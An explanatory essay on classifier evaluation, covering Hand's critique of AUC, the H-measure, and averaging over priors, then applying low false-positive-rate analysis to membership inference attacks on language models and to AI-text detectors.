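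A higher AUC does then mean a lower average loss. But the weights come from the classifier's own scores, and another classifier will spread its scores differently. Hand compared this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then calling the person with the larger number taller. The weights should be the same for both classifiers, because a missed cancer is equally serious whichever program missed it.

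X and Y show the effect when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives. X identifies a quarter of the cases as positive with certainty. Their chance of being positive is 1, so c is 1, misses cost nothing, and the loss is zero. One in three of the remaining cases is positive, so c is 1/3 and m is 1/2. Y identifies a quarter of the cases as negative with certainty, and the loss there is also zero. Two in three of the remaining cases are positive, so c is 2/3 and m is 2.

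The AUC therefore compares X's cost at m = 1/2, which is 0.5, with Y's cost at m = 2, which is 1. Both become 1/3 when the two error costs are rescaled to add up to 1, so the areas tie. But at either value of m, one classifier costs twice as much as the other.

Hand gave a similar example with two other curves that both had an AUC of 0.75. About 70% of the weight in the first curve's AUC was on equal error costs, while none of the weight in the second's was.

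### The H-measure

Hand's remedy was to fix the weights on c in advance and use them for every classifier. The default weight is 6c(1 − c), known to statisticians as the Beta(2,2) distribution. It is highest when the two errors cost the same and falls to zero at the extremes. The H-measure is

H = 1 − (classifier's average loss) / (average loss of the better constant rule)

where both averages use the best choice at each c. H is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Hand recommended that researchers who know something about the costs use their own weights, but also report the default version so that others can compare results.

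With equal numbers of positives and negatives, H is 0.35 for both X and Y, because the two curves are mirror images and the weights are symmetrical. With ten negatives for every positive, H is 0.49 for X and 0.04 for Y, while both AUCs remain 0.75.

X now has the higher H because H is calculated using the prior and the assumption that the two errors are probably about equally serious. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the two classifiers would have the same expected loss.

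Hand and Anagnostopoulos later changed the default weights in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). The guide to their software, *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024), explains that users usually consider errors on the rarer class more serious. The new weights peak where c equals the prior, which is where m is 1. With ten negatives for every positive, they give an H of about 0.47 for X and 0.11 for Y. X still scores higher, but Y's value has more than doubled, so H-measures from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same weights.

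Hand admitted that the default was arbitrary but thought this far less worrying than using different weights for different classifiers. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts H among the few measures that rank classifiers consistently with their total error cost.

H and AUC can give different rankings on real data. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers, each using different information about the customers. The second model had a higher AUC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models were barely better than guessing and Hand reported no margins of error, so the example doesn't establish which was better.

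### The reply: what if thresholds aren't optimal?

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) accepted Hand's algebra but rejected the assumption that users always choose the best threshold. Many users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

They proposed a different reading. Draw c at random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Separately, pick a case at random and use its score as the threshold. The expected loss, doubled so that it equals the error rate when costs are equal, is

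2 × prior × (1 − prior) × (1 − AUC) + (prior² + (1 − prior)²)/2

A higher AUC again means a lower loss, but both random draws now follow the same rules for every classifier. With equal class sizes, the loss is 0.375 for both X and Y, and 0.5 for random guessing.

This proves that AUC has at least one coherent meaning as an average loss, but the model behind it is hard to accept as a description of how people make decisions. The user chooses the threshold without regard to the costs, so someone for whom false alarms are ruinous is as likely to flag nearly everybody as someone for whom they are trivial. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 0.25, because the user often puts the threshold in the wrong place. Real users are probably somewhere between Hand's ideal decision-maker and one who ignores costs.

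Flach and colleagues also pointed out that, if one does want to assume optimal thresholds, H is close to an existing measure, the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve. That area weights every position on the cost plot's horizontal axis equally. They saw no better justification for H's bell-shaped weights than for equal weights, or for making the measure depend on the prior. X and Y both have an area of 1/6 under the cost curve, whatever the prior, so this measure doesn't show which to choose either.

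Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later linked several common performance measures to different ways of choosing a threshold. They advised users to pick the method that matches what they will know about the operating conditions, then compare expected losses. This is more useful than looking for one measure that suits everybody.

Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, found that both sides are partly right. AUC equals 0.5 plus the average Youden's index when every share of cases flagged, from none to all, is equally likely. Those weights are the same for every classifier, but users with the same costs will flag different shares with different classifiers. At m = 5, for example, someone using X should flag half of the positives, while someone using Y should flag nobody. So equal weights on shares become weights on costs that differ between classifiers, as Hand said.

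### Averaging over a stated range of priors

Medical researchers often have a fair idea of the error costs but expect the prior to differ between hospitals. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) applied Hand's criticism to this situation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They showed that a calibrated model's AUC can be read as its accuracy averaged over a range of priors, with weights that again come from the model's own scores.

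For X, the average gives a weight of 1/4 to a prior of 0, where its accuracy is 1, and 3/4 to a prior of 2/3, where its accuracy is 2/3. The total is 0.75, its AUC. For Y, the priors are 1 and 1/3. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of one half, which must be a slip, because it would give a perfect classifier an AUC of 0.5.)

Flores and colleagues recommended that users set the range of priors themselves. A hospital fixes the ratio of error costs and asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible priors. It then averages the model's net benefit over that range, weighting the log odds of the prior evenly. If the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half the weight falls on priors below one in 1,000. Flores and colleagues call this average a bounded DCA log score, where DCA stands for decision curve analysis.

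If both kinds of error cost the same and the prior is between 1% and 20%, then m is between 4 and 99, and X is better throughout that range, provided both models are calibrated. If the prior is between 20% and 80%, X and Y tie again. The method helps only as far as the user can narrow the range of the prior.

Unlike AUC and H, the new score uses the model's probabilities adjusted only for the change in prior, so a poorly calibrated model scores lower. In an example predicting death in hospital, the AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The method expresses both effects in the same units, so a hospital can see which matters more. About 10% of patients died and about 10% were African American, and Flores and colleagues warned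 that there were too few data to support general conclusions.

The averaging also assumes that changing the prior doesn't change what sick patients look like or what healthy patients look like. Webb and Ting's golfer example shows that this assumption can fail.

### When AUC is still a fair summary

The simplest defence of AUC against Hand's criticism, which is about costs, is that AUC measures ranking. An AUC of 0.75 means that a random positive outscores a random negative three times in four, whether the classifier is X, Y or any other. Flach and colleagues called this standard meaning "undoubtedly model-independent", and Hand accepts in his own software guide that AUC is coherent for anyone who thinks the relative seriousness of errors is irrelevant. A researcher can reasonably use AUC to find out whether a score carries any information about the true class.

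AUC is also safe to use when one curve dominates the other, because no choice of weights can then reverse the ranking. If the curves cross and their AUCs differ only slightly, a different choice of weights may reverse it. Plotting both curves will usually reveal this problem.

Screening with a fixed workload is a less clear case. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, argued that AUC is coherent if the user will flag a fixed share of cases but doesn't yet know what share. Different classifiers should then use different thresholds, because the workload sets the number of cases to flag. But AUC treats every share as equally likely, which they thought was seldom if ever appropriate.

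With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, a team that can check 55 cases would find about 50 positives using X and nine using Y. It finds more positives with X if it checks less than about 36% of the cases, and more with Y above that. Few teams looking for rare positives would weight the two ranges so that X and Y score the same.

If the workload is already known, there is no need to average at all. Baranovski describes a lender that scores ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay. From highest score to lowest, with R for an applicant who would repay and D for one who would default, two models rank them as follows:

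| Model | Ranking | AUC | Repayers in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R D R R R D R D D D | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | R R R D D D R D R D | 0.72 | 3 |

A lender with money for three loans should use model B. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks the remaining applicants better, but none of them will get a loan.

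## Detecting a language model's training data: results at very low false positive rates

Membership inference is the task of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The positives are the texts that were in it, called members, and the negatives are non-members. Like a lender with money for three loans, an author who wants to show that a company trained its language model on a particular book needs only the top of the ranking to be right, because a false accusation could be expensive and a few near-certain cases may be enough.

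Researchers also use membership inference to check whether test questions leaked into the training data and whether a developer has made a model "unlearn" a text. They call the methods attacks because membership can be private. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, showing that a person's record was in the training data reveals that the person had cancer.

### Turning the loss into a score

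A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1,

loss = (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 + 2.30)/4 = 1.18

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss is a sign that a text was in the training data. The simplest attack labels a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

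But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A standard software licence has a low loss on almost any model, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even if it was in the training data. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss attack's many false positives to this.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the loss attack alongside four attempts to correct for predictability:

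- subtracting a second model's loss on the same text
- dividing the loss by the size of the text after compression
- comparing the loss with the loss on slightly altered copies of the text
- using only the least probable tokens.

### Better than chance on average, useless at the top

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and kept another 25,000 as non-members. The loss attack classified about 60% of the pictures correctly at its best threshold, where its ROC curve was about 0.2 above the diagonal. But the curve was no higher than the diagonal at any FPR below 20%. Only 48% of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss were members, while the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

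The attack therefore resembles classifier Y, which could pick out half of the negatives but none of the positives. A high loss was good evidence that a picture was not in the training data, but a low loss might only mean that the picture was easy. The attack could help a developer show that a picture was not used for training, but it could not help someone else prove that it was.

Carlini and colleagues also described two hypothetical attacks on people's privacy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first reliably exposes anyone.

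Such an exposure would barely change the AUC. If an attack puts 0.1% of the members at the top of the list and orders everything else at random, its AUC is 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues put it at about 0.51, which is too high.) By the earlier formula for random scores, a test would need more than 2.5 million cases of each class for a lead of 0.0005 over random guessing to equal two standard errors.

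Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred this to precision because the share of members among the candidates is often unknown. They also built a stronger attack, LiRA, which trains many reference models, half of them with the example in question and half without. It then works out which group's results the target model's result fits better. For the image classifier, it did better on both measures:

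| Attack | Accuracy with equal classes | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier attack aimed only at unusual pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual pictures has the lowest accuracy because it makes no confident guesses about ordinary ones. It is still better than the loss attack for someone who needs a few reliable identifications.

### Logarithmic axes

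On an ordinary ROC graph 10 cm wide, FPRs up to 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre. Carlini and colleagues therefore used logarithmic scales, on which every tenfold change covers the same distance. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, FPRs below 0.1% occupy two fifths of it.

The diagonal is still a straight line on these axes, but a point's height above it is now log TPR − log FPR instead of Youden's index, so it depends only on the ratio TPR/FPR. LiRA's point at (0.001, 0.084) has a Youden's index of 0.083, less than half of what the loss attack reaches at its best threshold, but its TPR is 84 times what guessing would achieve at the same FPR. A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so a threshold with no false positives can't be plotted.

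AUC or accuracy is still enough to show whether a model leaks any information about its training data. The loss attack's 60% shows a leak, even though the attack doesn't identify members.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

Duan and colleagues ran their five attacks on Pythia, a family of open language models, using texts from the Pile, the public collection Pythia was trained on. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.513 on the Pile as a whole, and the best of the five had 0.558. No attack on any of the models exceeded 0.6 on any source in the Pile except code from GitHub.

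They found two likely reasons. The first is that developers usually train language models on an enormous amount of text and go through it only about once, so a single text has little effect. The attacks worked better on models whose developers had repeated the data. The second is that members and non-members are not clearly distinct, because 39% of the seven-word sequences in the average non-member from arXiv, a collection of research papers, also occurred in the training data.

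Earlier papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Duan and colleagues suspected that these came from test sets in which the non-members were newer than the members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, checked eight published test sets using "blind" classifiers, which look only at the text or caption and never consult the model. These did better than the best reported attack on all eight, including the following five:

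| Test set | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv papers, all months against one | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| LAION-MI image captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages written before 2017, and its non-members are pages written after the start of 2023. Checking only whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 gives a TPR of 52.3% at 5% FPR, and a classifier that uses all the words reaches 94.7%. The Gutenberg researchers had matched the books by year of publication, but the website had at some point changed the format of the notice at the front of each book, including a link that used to end in ".htm" and now ends in ".html".

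A classifier that doesn't use the model is sure to fall on the diagonal, on average, only if members and non-members are otherwise alike. In WikiMIA they differ in dates and wording, and a classifier that uses only those differences has a true positive rate of 94.7% at a false positive rate of 5%. An attack with a true positive rate of 43.2% at the same false positive rate is therefore far above the diagonal but well below that classifier. When a test set has differences like these, the right baseline is the ROC curve of a classifier that doesn't use the model.

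Shortcuts can be more damaging when results are measured at a low FPR instead of by AUC. The captions in LAION-MI were chosen so that members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But the non-members' captions came from a translation program that never produces a non-breaking space, which appears in 0.3% of the members' captions. A classifier that looked only for this character would have an AUC of about 0.5015, yet it would find 0.3% of the members with no false positives in the sample.

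Das and colleagues concluded that the existing evaluations reveal nothing about whether the models leak their training data. That is a fair conclusion about what the test sets can establish, but a blind classifier's success doesn't prove that an attack relies on the same shortcut. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on GitHub code, a blind classifier had an AUC of 0.79 and the loss attack had 0.81. But at a low FPR, the blind classifier found no members and the loss attack found 37% of them. The loss attack probably used other information there, although a better blind classifier might have closed the gap.

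### Random splits and stronger attacks

The clean solution is to divide the texts at random before training. Developers of large models rarely publish such a split, but *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers one from Pythia, whose developers shuffled the training texts and saved copies of the model during training. For a copy saved partway through the first pass, the texts already used are members and those still to come are non-members. Because the texts were shuffled, this split is random.

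On this split, the blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five sizes of Pythia did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above 0.5. At 1% FPR, their TPRs ranged from 0.6% to 2.5%.

The 2.5% could be due to chance. The standard errors of about 0.013 imply a test set of roughly 1,000 texts of each kind, so the attack found 25 members with ten false positives. A single random guesser would do this well less than 1% of the time, but there were 30 combinations of attack and model, and the best of 30 independent guessers would do this well about one time in six. The same attack also did worse on the larger models.

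These attacks use little compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack that uses much more would succeed. They trained more than 4,000 language models to run LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. With a random split and one pass through the data, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. The near-chance results of the low-compute attacks therefore reflect the weakness of those attacks as well as how little a model retains of any one text.

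In one experiment, a second pass through the data raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744 but made the attack less successful at low FPRs. The two ROC curves cross, so a researcher who reported only AUC would conclude that the second pass exposed the data more, while one who reported only TPR at a low FPR would conclude that it exposed the data less.

Hayes and colleagues tested a model trained on about 7 million examples, comparing these members with about as many non-members. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, 713 were members and 287 were not. The FPR at this threshold is only about 0.004%, but the TPR is only about 0.01%, or 2.5 times the FPR. Precision is 71% here, but it would be about 2.4% if only one candidate in 100 were a member.

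The most recent large comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. It matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier's AUC was within 0.02 of 0.50 on every kind of text. The best attacks averaged 0.68, and one of them, the loss divided by compressed size, is among the oldest and simplest.

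That average combines very different results. For the eight most effective attacks, the mean AUC was 0.50 on academic papers and about 0.9 on two sets of school mathematics problems. A publisher of academic papers should therefore expect much worse results from the same attack than a publisher of mathematics exercises.

On those two mathematics sets, one attack had AUCs of 0.10 and 0.09. The attack relies on extra text placed before the candidate disrupting the model's predictions more for members. With mathematics problems, the extra text served as a worked example and improved the predictions. Reversing the scores would give AUCs of about 0.90 on both sets, but it wouldn't help on most other kinds of text, where the attack was close to chance.

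When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members with non-members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. On mathematical web pages, the AUC of the loss attack rose by 0.29, while that of the version that divides the loss by the text's compressed size fell by 0.31. Other differences between members and non-members can therefore hide a real signal of membership or create a false one.

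### How many non-members a low FPR needs

With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false positive. If the true rate were 0.1%, counts of zero, one or two false positives would all be common. One false positive in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.003% to 0.56%.

Finding no false positives doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent non-members produce none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses for side effects in small medical trials:

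p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, this is close to 3/n for all but very small samples:

| Non-members, with no false positives | Upper limit for the true FPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The same limit applies if the researcher sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring non-member, so that the sample has no false positives. The limit doesn't account for trying several attacks and reporting the best.

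*OLMo-Detect* has between 113 and 1,040 non-members for each kind of text. That is enough for a rough AUC, but at 1% FPR the smallest set allows only one false positive. Even Carlini and colleagues' 25,000 non-members are too few for an FPR of 0.001%, which would be a quarter of a false positive. They ran each attack ten times, but the combined 250,000 trials would still allow only two false positives. Their conclusion is safe because LiRA's TPR at that threshold was 2.2%, which would still be 220 times the FPR if the true FPR were ten times higher than stated.

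The number of false positives allowed must also be a whole number. *ImpMIA* (2025), which presents another attack, notes that an FPR of 0.01% allows two false positives with 25,000 non-members and five with 55,000. The attack performed better with the larger set, and the paper attributes this to the extra false positives allowed. Papers that report a TPR at a very low FPR should therefore also report the number of non-members.

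### Detectors of AI-written text

Many researchers who build detectors of AI-written text now report TPR at 1% FPR too, with AI-written texts as the positives. They usually set this strict limit because wrongly accusing a person of using AI is unacceptable, as *AEyeDE* (2026) explains. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) compared two detectors with high AUCs and found average TPRs of 73.1% and 81.9% at this FPR. The gap was much larger in *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026), where an older detector called DetectGPT averaged 0.5%, less than the 1% expected from guessing, while simply scoring each text by its likelihood averaged 52%.

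Detectors can be compared fairly when their FPRs are fixed at the same value. Without a fixed FPR, the detectors in *Style as a Confound* (2026) had FPRs from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same academic texts, all written before ChatGPT. Fixing the FPR requires human-written texts to set the threshold. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 5,000 abstracts for most of its experiments, so about 50 (1%) were above the threshold, and the true FPR for similar abstracts is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on only 200 human texts. Neither flagged any, and the paper reported an FPR of zero, but the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

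In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) proposed that schools and employers first choose the highest FPR they will accept. Pangram was the only detector they tested that met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. Their data included about 2,000 human-written passages in six genres, according to their business school, Chicago Booth. Showing that a rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 passages with no false positives, so the whole collection is large enough, but an average genre, with about 330 passages, is not. An employer who screens only résumés would need to test more résumés to be confident that the limit holds.
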